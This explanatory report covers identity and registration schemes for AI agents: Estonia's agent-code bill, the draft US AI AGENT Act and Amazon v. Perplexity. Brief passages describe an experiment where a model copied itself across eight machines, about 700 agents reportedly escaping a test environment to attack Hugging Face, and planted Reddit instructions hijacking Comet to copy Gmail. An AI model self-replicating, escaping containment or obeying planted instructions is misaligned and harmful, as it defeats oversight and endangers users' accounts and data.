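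| Cap one person's spending across several agents | The principal, registered only once (thin identity) |
| Stop a faulty copy and its sub-agents | The instance and its links |
| Penalise the AI agent itself | Software that shares the same goals (thick identity) |

### Registering agents like companies

Several legal scholars propose putting agents on an official register. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) compares some of these schemes with its own. Noam Kolt has surveyed proposals that include identifiers comparable to business registrations. Blycha and colleagues object that such an identifier shows only that an agent was involved. It may also lead to a responsible person, depending on what the register records.

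Kevin Werbach's *Agents, Inc.* (2026) proposes three levels of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds its function, the responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy, and gives the deployer legal protections in return. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is money set aside for claims, and a contract for settling disputes. Thin identity begins at the second level, because that is the first to require a record of the responsible company. The third level helps with the $1,000 A-corp problem, because a victim could claim against the bond.

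A register can be used to identify the party responsible for an agent, but not to determine whether that party is liable. Kolt notes that under agency law, a principal's liability depends partly on how much control it exercises over the agent. An operator might therefore escape liability by not controlling its agent at all. Kolt would instead assign liability based on who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it.

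Werbach would give deployers an incentive to register, whereas Arbel and colleagues think registration will eventually have to be compulsory. Some people harmed by an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never had a chance to check its credentials. Some agents will present false credentials, and some buyers and sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would require agents to show a credential and businesses to check it, perhaps starting with high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

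Compulsory registration would still miss agents that nobody admits to running. Blycha and colleagues describe an October 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers tested whether an openly available AI model could copy itself across a network of eight machines. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, and the model reached all eight in four of five trials. A copy that spreads this way has no deployer to receive a complaint or shut it down. Blycha and colleagues propose that banks, computing companies and other businesses refuse any agent without a registered credential. This would cut the copy off from services it has to buy, but it could keep running on machines it had already taken over.

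The EU's AI Act includes a narrower register, in which providers must list certain high-risk AI systems before selling them. It records each system and its provider. Blycha and colleagues think most agents probably fall outside it.

### How far the standards have got

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that developers had new tools to mark and track AI-generated content but used them inconsistently, and that people could remove or forge the marks fairly easily. Those tools mostly label text and images, but an agent's payment needs a different kind of label.

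In April 2026, *AI Identity* assessed ten standards and official documents that might supply an agent ID, and found that none covered everything from issuing an agent's identity to governing its behaviour. It rated only the related standards WIMSE and SPIFFE, assessed as a pair, as ready for use. These give each running program a short-lived credential, but they don't establish what the program may do. OAuth works when a person authorises one agent, but it doesn't handle longer chains, in which that agent authorises a second and the second a third. Each agent in such a chain should pass on only permissions it holds, but no widely used standard lets a shop at the end of the chain check this.

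Seven months later, Blycha and colleagues judged that the technical standards were improving quickly. A business could use them to confirm that an agent existed and had permission to enter a system, but still could not use them to establish who was legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had validly authorized it to act.

Many companies have not adopted even the existing tools. According to figures in *AI Identity*, only 21.9% of organisations give agents identities of their own, and 45.6% run them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key and one of them pays the wrong supplier, the supplier can tell from its records which company paid, but not which agent. If the company cancels the key, the other nine agents stop too.

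## Estonia's agent code

Estonia plans to let people register an official code for the AI agents that act for them. The code would link an agent's action to a responsible person, which is all that thin identity requires. Estonia would extend the national identity system that banks and public offices already use every day, whereas most proposals for agent IDs depend on a new registry that these institutions would have to start consulting.

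Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed the plan to give AI agents digital identities in June 2026, on the advice of the Eesti.ai board. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) says the main reason is that people should not have to give an AI assistant access to all their rights, services and data. An owner should be able to limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or acting within a financial limit.

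Michal described the code as "an AI personal identification code" in a post on X that appears in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). Some journalists concluded that agents would get rights of their own. Bloomberg's headline was "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers". Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gave his personal view in *Built for Delegation* (2026). He objected that nearly all the coverage had missed what Estonia was building. He wrote that Estonia wanted to let agents use the system through which Estonians already act for one another, and was not currently trying to give agents rights or legal personhood.

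### A public number and a secret key

Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code. State registries, banks, pharmacies and school portals file their records under it, so two organisations that exchange data can be sure they mean the same person. Much of this exchange runs over X-Road, a network that carries several billion queries a year, most of them between machines.

The personal code is not secret. It appears on invoices and class lists, and Ilves compares it to an address. A thief can't log in or sign a document with the code alone, because both require a separate credential. Estonians use an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, each with its own keys and PINs. They log in this way nearly 500 million times a year and make more than 100 million legally binding digital signatures. For a population of about 1.4 million, that is roughly one login a day and more than one signature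 a week per resident.

The system also handles mandates. A parent can see a child's prescriptions and school records, and an adult can manage an elderly parent's affairs through the health portal. One user of a company's bank account may only view it, another may prepare payments, and only a board member may approve payments above a threshold. Ilves counts at least 191 permissions that he can give to someone else for tax and customs reporting alone.

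Each mandate is a machine-readable record that links the code of whoever grants the authority to the code of whoever receives it. It also shows what the recipient may do and until when. The person granting the authority often signs the record digitally. The record must include a code for the recipient, so software without one cannot receive a mandate.

### The accountant and the bookkeeping agent

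Ilves explains the plan by comparing an accountant with a bookkeeping agent. Suppose the owner of a bakery hires an accountant to file the company's taxes. The owner uses the tax board's portal to give the accountant's code permission to file returns until the end of the year. The accountant then logs in with her own ID card. The tax board knows that she is not the owner, what the owner allows her to do and when her authority ends. If she leaves early, the owner cancels the mandate without having to change any passwords.

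The owner now wants an agent to do the same work. Software can already reconcile the bank statements and draft the return, but it has no code of its own, so the owner lets it use her login. The agent can then do anything she can do in the portal, and the tax board's records show everything it does, including its mistakes, as hers.

With an agent code, the owner could give the software a mandate like the accountant's. In the design Ilves describes, the new code has the same format as a personal code but comes from a visibly different series, probably one beginning with 9. A separate register links it to its owner. The shared format should make the new codes easier to store in existing databases.

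| | Accountant | Agent with the owner's login | Agent with an agent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears to be acting | The accountant | The owner | Software acting for the owner |
| What the portal allows | What the mandate permits | Everything the owner may do | What the mandate permits |
| How the owner ends access | Cancels the mandate | Changes or blocks her own credentials | Cancels the mandate |

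A bank could give the agent's code permission to prepare payments but not to approve them, so a person would have to sign off on each one. The bank could also let the agent approve payments up to a set amount and leave larger ones to the owner. Banks already offer these settings for human users of company accounts.

### What the code identifies

Ilves describes the agent code as a "linked machine identity" that belongs to a person and that the person's software can use, although the name suggests a separate number for every agent. He cites Taavi Kotka, an Estonian technology entrepreneur, who points out that someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day. The bakery owner could switch to another company's bookkeeping agent in March and install an update in April without changing her code. By contrast, India requires black-box trading algorithms to be registered again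 when their logic changes.

The disadvantage is that, unlike an instance-level ID, the code alone doesn't show which of her agents acted. This could also weaken the limits on what each agent may do. Suppose one of her agents files taxes and another searches travel websites for flights. If both use the same code and the tax board checks only that code, the flight-search agent can file tax returns too. An attacker who plants instructions on a travel website might then get into the company's tax account. Ilves's design links the machine identity to one or more agents and their delegations, which could keep the two agents' permissions separate. But the tax board would need some way to tell which agent was logging in, such as a separate credential for each.

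A single lasting code also raises the tracking problem Chan and colleagues described, because offices and banks could match their records of the agent just as they now match records of its owner. Estonians already accept this for their personal codes, but an agent may leave many more records than its owner.

### The autumn draft

Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, took charge of the plan. She had previously run e-Residency, the programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. In *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, Vahtras (2026) called in September for bridging an "accountability gap" and discussed how to register agents.

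Her draft law was more modest than the plan announced in June, which would have let both people and companies register several agents each. The draft lets only individuals register at first, with one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The government would see how this worked before deciding on further steps. Daily Baltic also describes the registration as one additional code that distinguishes a person from the agents acting for them, so several agents may be able to share it.

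As a company, the bakery could not register a code for its bookkeeping agent, although companies have many of the repetitive tasks that agents do well. The owner could register one for herself and perhaps have the bakery give that code a mandate. But the code would belong to her, so if she sold the bakery, the new owner would have to set up the agent again.

Registration also appears to be voluntary, since the draft allows it but doesn't require it. (The draft US AI AGENT Act would instead register the providers of agents.) An owner has some reason to register, because a mandate lets her limit the agent's access. Chan's instance IDs, by contrast, mostly benefit other people.

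Even so, a voluntary code can identify the agents that use it but can't confirm that any other user is a person. If a tax return arrives under an agent code, the tax board knows that software filed it, but a return under a personal code could come from the owner or from an agent using her login. Some owners will keep sharing their logins because it is easier, and others because they want an agent to do something that a service allows only people to do.

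### Cybernetica's objections

The government gave ministries and others 12 days to comment on the draft. On October 19, *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in Estonia's Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reported criticism from practitioners, state bodies and lawyers. The other ministries had not yet taken a position. When the deadline passed, the State Chancellery, the office that supports the prime minister, was the only government body that had approved the draft.

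The most detailed public criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, the company called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, warned that adopting it unchanged could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it.

Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told the public broadcaster ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent also needs strong authentication and a way to sign, both about as secure as an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. If the agent code is public like the personal code, its safety depends entirely on the agent's credential.

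A person's credentials don't transfer easily to software. Someone who logs in with an ID card has the card in hand and types a PIN from memory. An agent that works overnight without its owner has to store its secret somewhere or access it through another service.

Ansper warned that weak agent credentials could lower the security of the whole system if users also gave their agents broad authority. Suppose the bakery owner protects her own account with Smart-ID, but her agent uses a password saved in a file. If she has given the agent all her permissions, a thief who gets the file can use them without having to get past Smart-ID.

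The government could answer that people already take a similar risk when they let agents use their logins. An agent that can only file tax returns would be safer than one with the owner's full access, even if its credential were somewhat weaker. But this answer depends on owners choosing narrow mandates. With 191 permissions for tax and customs alone, many might grant everything just to get the agent working.

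Signing is a separate problem from logging in because a signature commits someone to a document, whereas a login shows who is using a service. If the agent cannot sign, the owner has to sign each contract or application herself, which gives her a chance to check it but slows the agent down. If the agent can sign, the law has to specify whether the owner is bound by a document she has never read. The recipient also needs to be able to tell whether the owner or the agent signed the document.

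Vahtras replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give AI agents their own identities. This addresses the fear that Estonia is creating artificial citizens, but not Ansper's objection. A weak credential might do little harm if the code only labelled work that the owner had already approved, but once an agent can use the code to file a return or move money, the credential has to be strong enough to stop other people from using it.

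### The cabinet's approval

The cabinet approved the bill on November 12, less than five months after the June announcement. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the bill would amend the Public Information Act, which also contains Estonia's rules on state databases, to let people register a unique agent code. The government's stated aims were to make clear whether a person or an agent had acted, and to keep agents' actions safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a publicity stunt, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026).

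Even with cabinet approval, the bill must pass three readings in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, to become law. Estonia holds a parliamentary election in March 2027, and bills that the outgoing parliament has not passed by the end of its term lapse.

### The promised financial limit

Michal had presented spending limits as part of the plan from the start. In an X post that Gizmodo quoted, he wrote that owners must be able to specify that an agent may "act within a fixed monetary limit". The Estonian government gave no amount and did not say whether the limit would apply to each payment or to the total. Walmart's planned limits have the same ambiguity.

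The draft Daily Baltic described in October provides for a code, a link to a person and a shared register in which authorities can check whom an agent represents. None of these restricts spending. The government's November aims include control over agents but are much less specific than Michal's promise.

Enforcing a financial limit would take more than the agent code. The owner would have to record the limit in a mandate, and her bank would have to read it. The bank would then have to recognise which payments came from the agent and refuse any that exceeded the limit. The code helps the bank recognise the agent if the agent uses it.

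A separate agent code would still let a bank limit an agent's spending without restricting the customer's own payments. The bank already knows the customer's personal code, so it can add up her spending without an agent code, but it can't easily separate her purchases from the agent's. If both use her login, a €500 monthly cap on the agent would also stop her from paying her rent. Even with a separate code, the cap would not cover her accounts at other banks.

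The code would help less with one of the problems Vahtras used to justify the plan. She pointed out that agents can search for cheap flights, choose a seat and buy the ticket, and that users may give them credit card details to do so. But an airline needs only those details to take the payment, and a foreign airline has little reason to consult an Estonian register. A token like the one in ChatGPT Wallet addresses this risk more directly, because the agent can pay without the real card number.

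### How a public office would check an agent

A mandate is useful only if the office that receives the agent's request can check it. The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) is working on such checks in a project called Reason Reserve (Aruait in Estonian), which has a budget of €1 million and runs from May 2026 to April 2028. According to RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the agent code initiative covers how a person or business gives an agent authority, while Reason Reserve mainly covers how a public service verifies that authority and records what the agent does.

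One of RIA's examples is an agent that helps with a permit application. If a homeowner asks her agent to apply for permission to build an extension, the planning office first has to establish whom the agent represents. When the agent asks for records about the house, the office checks whether the agent may see them, and for what purpose. Submitting the application requires another check, because RIA does not want permission to read information to imply permission to act on it.

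The homeowner might also have to review the finished application and sign it with her own ID card. RIA states that authorising an agent to carry out a task does not settle whether a person must approve or sign the result. The office would keep a record of what the agent did and under whose authority, so that it could trace a mistake later.

RIA also wants owners to be able to withdraw an agent's authority and prevent any further action under it. The office therefore has to check the mandate before accepting an application, even if it already checked when the agent logged in. Otherwise, it could accept an application that the agent submits at 12:05 under a mandate the homeowner cancelled at noon.

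Estonia already has some of the necessary software. A system called Pääsuke lets connected services manage and verify who may represent whom. Reason Reserve will examine whether existing systems like this can handle agents, draft common requirements for public services and test a process from start to finish. The test should show where a person needs to step in. RIA worries that without common rules, public services could end up with incompatible systems or depend on foreign companies' products.

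These are many of the questions Ansper raised, but RIA has not yet chosen a detailed design. The project ends more than seventeen months after the cabinet approved the bill, so if parliament passes the bill quickly, people could have agent codes before most offices know how to check them. Banks may have to develop their own checks anyway, because Reason Reserve concentrates on public services.

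## The draft US AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a US registry of companies that provide agents, whereas Estonia's bill would let people register a code for the agents that act for them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would run the US registry. The largest US online platforms would have to admit a registered company's agents, but a company that broke the rules could lose that access.

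Warner released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the commerce committee. The introduced version has the same main parts as the draft, judging by an analysis from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The Miami Herald reported in June that two senators had revived a similar bill, which would stop large platforms from discriminating against outside services, after earlier versions died amid strong opposition from the technology industry.

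### From registration to a purchase

The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) covers agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The definition includes shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services, so a chatbot company with that many customers would have to admit its rivals' agents.

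A startup that offers a shopping agent must register with the FTC before the agent uses a platform's interface for agents. The FTC may allow self-attestation, in which the startup declares that it complies. The FTC or an independent certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.

When a customer authorises the agent at a large online shop, the shop must be able to verify that the agent is making requests on her behalf. The agent can then do what she could do in her account, on the same terms. She must also have an easy way to cancel her permission, with prompt notice to the shop.

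The draft doesn't specify whether the agent can start work before the evaluation is complete. If it can, it could shop for people for six months without anyone outside the company having examined it. If it has to wait, new products would be delayed. For example, a 180-day wait from their launch would have kept OpenAI's dots out of these interfaces until March 2027.

Certification bodies would periodically assess agents against published standards. If an agent passed, the FTC would presume that it meets its duties unless there was evidence otherwise. A certification body couldn't get most of its revenue from any single platform or agent provider, but all of its revenue could come from the companies it certifies. That would give it a reason to skimp on checks, as TRUSTe did.

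### Duties to the user

The draft gives agents duties like those of a lawyer or trustee, who must put the client's interests first. An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It may not sell her data or use it for advertising. She can't waive these protections by accepting terms of service. Because software can't pay a fine, the duties effectively fall on its provider, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

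The agent must also keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request. A family whose agent booked flights for the wrong weekend could use the records to find out how it happened. The records would be less useful to other people the agent has harmed, because the draft doesn't require providers to share them with a shop or a victim, and the user can tell the agent to delete them. Someone who used an agent to run a scam could have the records deleted before the police asked for them.

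An agent may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express and specific permission, and the second agent must have the same duties as the first. For example, a shopping agent would need the user's permission before letting a travel company's agent book a hotel with the user's account. The wording does not make clear whether an agent also needs permission to create sub-agents that its own provider runs.

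### What goes into the registry

Under the draft's text, only the provider registers. A company with five agents would register once, and the draft doesn't require a separate number for each agent or instance. Descriptions of the draft differ on this point. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* refers to registered agents, while DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) applies the duty to both agents and their providers.

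A provider could update its model every week without registering again. But a platform that knows only the provider can't tell which of a million running copies is sending spam. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have to identify or write standards for verifying an agent's identity, and these could include instance IDs.

The definition of a provider includes anyone who runs an agent for their own use. A programmer who writes a shopping agent at home would therefore have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a large shop's agent interface, even if it placed only one order a month. Unlike India's trading rules, the draft has no exemption for small users.

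Under the draft Act, a platform must be able to verify that a user authorised an agent's request, but it doesn't have to know the user's legal name. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported a stricter requirement, that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. If someone has a social media account under a false name, the platform would learn which account the agent acts for and which company provides the agent. It could then block the agent or complain to the provider, but finding the person could still require a court order.

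### No spending limit

The draft sets no cap on an agent's total spending and doesn't require human sign-off for purchases of any size. Its closest rule to a numerical limit lets platforms set thresholds for how often agents send requests and charge a reasonable fee above them. This protects a platform's computers from an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour, but it doesn't limit spending, because an agent could spend $10,000 in a single request.

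A user could still set a spending limit, since her authorisation must be limited in scope, and an agent that ignored the limit would be acting against her directions. The FTC could also write special terms for particular kinds of business, taking financial security into account, and might choose to use this power to require spending caps or human sign-off.

Without a spending limit, a dispute would depend on what the user could reasonably expect. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of someone who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she had in mind. If the room cost $700, a $300 limit would have stopped the booking before payment. Under the draft, the user could complain to the FTC afterward, and the agency would have to decide whether $700 was a reasonable price for a good hotel.

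The law firm notes that the draft also doesn't settle who bears the loss or when an agent's purchase legally binds the customer. Federal agencies would form a working group to propose ways to prevent agents' mistakes, fraud and misuse from harming businesses and the government, but its task doesn't cover harm to consumers.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has focused on liability instead. At a hearing on September 30, he called for a law making technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Such a law would give companies a reason to prevent harm even where no platform checks registrations.

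### What a provider could lose

The FTC could remove a provider from the registry if the provider or one of its agents violated the duties. Removal would be a severe penalty for a company that sells shopping agents, because few customers would keep an agent that couldn't use the largest shops.

However, deregistration applies to the whole company. If a provider has two million users and its agent mistreats 500 of them, all two million could lose their agent on every large platform. The FTC might hesitate to do that to a popular service. It could instead fine the provider for 500 violations, because the draft counts each affected user as a separate violation. A platform can also refuse a particular agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud.

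The penalty depends on the platforms' cooperation. Under the draft, a platform "may" refuse agents from unregistered providers, but as CyberScoop points out, the FTC can't prohibit platforms from admitting them. Most platforms would probably refuse, since many would rather not admit competing agents at all.

An agent could also avoid the interface by controlling a user's browser and appearing to the platform as the user. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address such agents. Amazon accuses Perplexity's agent of doing something similar. A provider that lost its registration could switch to this method.

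Losing access to large platforms also wouldn't stop an agent from shopping at smaller websites, posting spam on a hobby forum or moving money through a bank with 20 million customers. A scammer whose agent makes phone calls would have no reason to register. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, companies' liability under consumer protection law already extends to their autonomous agents, so the FTC could still act in these cases. But it would have to find the company and bring a case, whereas a platform can refuse an agent immediately.

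### The argument for guaranteed access

Sen. Mark Warner presents the bill mainly as a competition measure. His office's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) warns that dominant platforms could block competing agents or steer users toward their own products. The law professor Goodman uses Amazon as an example in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026). Under the bill, a customer could use her own agent to shop on Amazon, and if she chose Amazon's Alexa instead, it would have to serve her interests rather than Amazon's.

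Goodman compares this to the 1968 Carterfone decision, in which the US communications regulator made telephone companies let customers attach other companies' devices to the network. Customers could then choose their equipment, and new businesses formed to supply it. Warner has tried to apply the same idea to the internet since 2019, when he introduced a bill to let people use independent services with their social media accounts.

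The guarantee of access also gives providers a reason to register. Warner's bill would require large platforms to build the separate entrance for agents that Chan and colleagues suggested, and to keep it open on fair terms. A startup could gain millions of potential customers by registering if Amazon or another large shop would otherwise block it.

In return, platforms would lose some of their freedom to refuse agents. A platform that refuses an agent for failing its security standards would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem (14 days in the June draft). The platform could keep the agent out in the meantime, but the provider could appeal, and the FTC could order the platform to admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary. This would help honest competitors that a platform excludes on a pretext. It would also make platforms more cautious about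 blocking agents they only suspect, which may be the dangerous ones.

### Cost, delay and the FTC's capacity

Platforms would have to build and document interfaces for agents they don't control, and Davis Wright Tremaine asks how much this would expose the platforms to new attacks. Platforms could recover some of the cost through fees, which would fall hardest on small agent providers. Agent providers would also lose income from advertising based on users' data, so the firm expects more of them to charge subscriptions.

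The draft's deadlines would make the work harder:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 120 days after the act becomes law | Platforms document their interfaces for competing providers |
| 180 days after the act becomes law | The FTC writes rules for verifying and cancelling a user's permission, and NIST identifies or publishes technical standards |
| One year after the act becomes law | The FTC issues its main regulations |
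| 180 days after a provider registers | The FTC or a certification body evaluates the registration |

Platforms would have to document their interfaces 60 days before NIST's standards were due, and might then have to change them. A provider that registered a year after the act became law could wait another six months for its evaluation. The one-page summary from Sen. Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), promises a regulatory environment "swift enough to approve innovative user services", which is hard to reconcile with a six-month evaluation.

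The FTC would also have to hear appeals from providers, review platforms' fees, handle complaints and regularly check compliance. The June draft provides no extra money for this. Because people who run their own agents count as providers, the number of registrations could be very large. If 100,000 people registered in a year, the FTC and the certification bodies would have to evaluate about 270 registrations a day. They could keep up by accepting most self-attestations without checking them, but then registration would show little more than that someone had filled in a form.

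Goodman also thinks the registration requirement may rely on the FTC being more independent than it now is. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. An administration could use the registry to exclude a company it disliked from every large platform.

Goodman also doubts whether anyone can verify an agent's loyalty. If an agent buys $140 shoes when a similar pair costs $138, it may have chosen them for their better reviews, or the shop may have paid the agent's provider a commission. The required records would show the purchase but not necessarily the reason, and Goodman notes that AI agents' explanations of their reasoning are not yet reliable. She also points out that the EU has had trouble enforcing its rules requiring large platforms to work with outside services. She still sees some value in setting requirements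 early, because they could push companies and standards bodies to develop better auditing.

### Finding agents inside networks

When Warner introduced the bill, he cited an attack that month on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's agents had carried it out after escaping a test environment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The registry would probably not have prevented the attack, because no user had authorised the agents and they broke into Hugging Face's systems instead of asking for access.

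The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from September 2026, comes closer to addressing that problem. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want organisations to be able to find the agents on their own networks, verify who built them, monitor them and cut off their access. A hospital, for example, may not know that an employee has switched on an agent or that a supplier's software contains one. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that the bill would direct NIST to write standards and best practices for these tasks.

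Gottheimer compared agents to cars, which need licence plates, and said the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". But NIST's standards are usually voluntary, so an agent would get one only if its developer or the organisation using it adopted the standards. The bill's advantage over a registry is that it doesn't rely on agents' owners to come forward. A hospital can scan its network for unregistered agents and disconnect them, but it can't stop the same agents on someone else's network.

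Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said in August 2026 that government agencies had no unified identity system for their own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). He called for a common system that would give each agent the equivalent of a birth certificate, which agencies could use to decide what the agent may do.

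Cossa worries that agents reverse a basic rule of government security, under which users and devices get only the access they need. Agencies now give an agent everything it needs to work independently, so an agent that reads intelligence reports for an analyst may be able to open far more files than any single task requires. Cossa's office planned to start testing identity tools in the autumn. Its job is easier than the FTC's would be, because the government can require its own staff to register agents and can block unregistered ones from its networks.

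## Amazon v. Perplexity and agents that do not identify themselves

An online shop can't choose its customers' software the way a government agency can choose what runs on its own network. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent worked inside customers' accounts while appearing to be an ordinary browser. The case has since tested whether a website can use the law to make agents identify themselves.

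The agent is part of Comet, a web browser that Perplexity launched in July 2025. A customer who is logged in to Amazon can tell Comet's assistant to buy something, and it clicks through the shop in her account. The companies had already argued about an earlier product. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, describes how Perplexity placed orders in 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the shop until the companies reached a deal.

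Amazon noticed Comet in August 2025 and told Perplexity that agents had to operate openly. A Perplexity executive replied that Comet was not "agentic", according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which quotes Amazon's complaint. Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon sued, asking the court to keep Perplexity's agents out of its protected systems and claiming losses "well in excess of $260,000". These are Amazon's allegations, and no court has tried them.

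### Why Comet looked like a customer

Every request a browser sends to a website includes a line of text, called the User-Agent, that describes the browser. The browser's maker can write anything there, and the website cannot check it. Comet sent the same text as Google Chrome.

Amazon calls this a disguise, but the practice is common. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, explains that many websites search the User-Agent for names they recognise and disable features for other browsers, so new browsers copy the established ones. Chrome's own User-Agent includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", and two smaller browsers, Vivaldi and Brave, often send Chrome's. However, Vivaldi's User-Agent conceals only the browser's brand, while Comet's also concealed whether a person or an agent was clicking. Amazon says that other browsers with built-in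 agents send a distinct User-Agent when the agent is acting.

The other information Amazon received did not help it identify the agent either. Comet runs on the customer's computer, so its requests come from her home internet address and carry her login.

| What the shop receives | A person using Chrome | Comet's agent | An agent that signs its requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-Agent text | Chrome's | Chrome's | Whatever the operator chooses |
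| Internet address | The customer's | The customer's | The customer's or the operator's |
| Login | The customer's | The customer's | The customer's |
| Signature | None | None | One that matches the operator's key |

Amazon still knew whose account each order came from, but not whether the customer had placed it herself. To find out, its engineers spent "significant time" on a forensic analysis of network traffic, looking for small differences between Comet's traffic and that of ordinary customers. A website can use such differences to block an agent until the agent's maker removes them.

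### The argument over identification

Security is one of Amazon's two main reasons for wanting to know when an agent is shopping. Researchers at Brave planted instructions on a Reddit page. When a Comet user asked for a summary of the page, the attack took over the user's Perplexity account and copied email from Gmail. A similar attack could make an agent order goods for a thief. If Amazon knew that an agent was placing an order, it could ask the customer to confirm any new delivery address. Educated Guesswork replies that other browser flaws can do as much damage, and asks whether Amazon also worries about browser makers that do too little to fix them.

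The other reason is advertising. Advertisers pay Amazon to show their ads to people, so Amazon has to find and remove agents' views before billing them. This would be easy if agents identified themselves. But advertising also gives Amazon a motive to keep agents out, because it earned $17.7 billion from ads in the third quarter of 2025 and an agent looking for the cheapest batteries can ignore the sponsored ones.

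Perplexity argues that an agent acting on a user's instructions has the "same permissions" as the user and so doesn't need to identify itself, according to TechCrunch's *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing*. It compares Comet to a human assistant. An executive's assistant can order printer paper from the executive's account without telling the shop who is typing. The comparison is weaker on security, because a trick that fools one assistant affects one employer, while an instruction planted on a web page can reach every Comet user whose agent reads it.

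Perplexity also says that Amazon wants to shut out competitors. In its appeal, it accused Amazon of trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). If Comet identified itself, Amazon could block it. Amazon's letter gives some support to this fear, because in it Amazon demanded that Perplexity identify its agents and also "respect decisions Amazon makes" about them.

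Educated Guesswork warns that if a website can use its terms to control how a visitor's browser behaves, it could also forbid ad blockers and sue the maker of any browser that includes one.

### Who "accessed" Amazon?

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. It could rely on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have agreed to it (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

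On March 9, 2026, the district court issued a preliminary injunction, temporarily barring Perplexity's agents from protected areas of Amazon's shop while the case continued. It found that Amazon was likely to win because Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to FindLaw. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17 that the Ninth Circuit had paused it for the length of the appeal.

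The appeal depended on whether the customer or Perplexity was using Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon's lawyer argued that Perplexity must be the one acting, because the agent stops if it loses this connection. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said at the hearing, according to Stockopedia.

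On August 4, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity and cancelled the injunction. McCarthy (2026) quotes much of the opinion in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges held that customers had accessed Amazon through their own computers, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of customers who used agents. The EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the ruling legally and technically correct.

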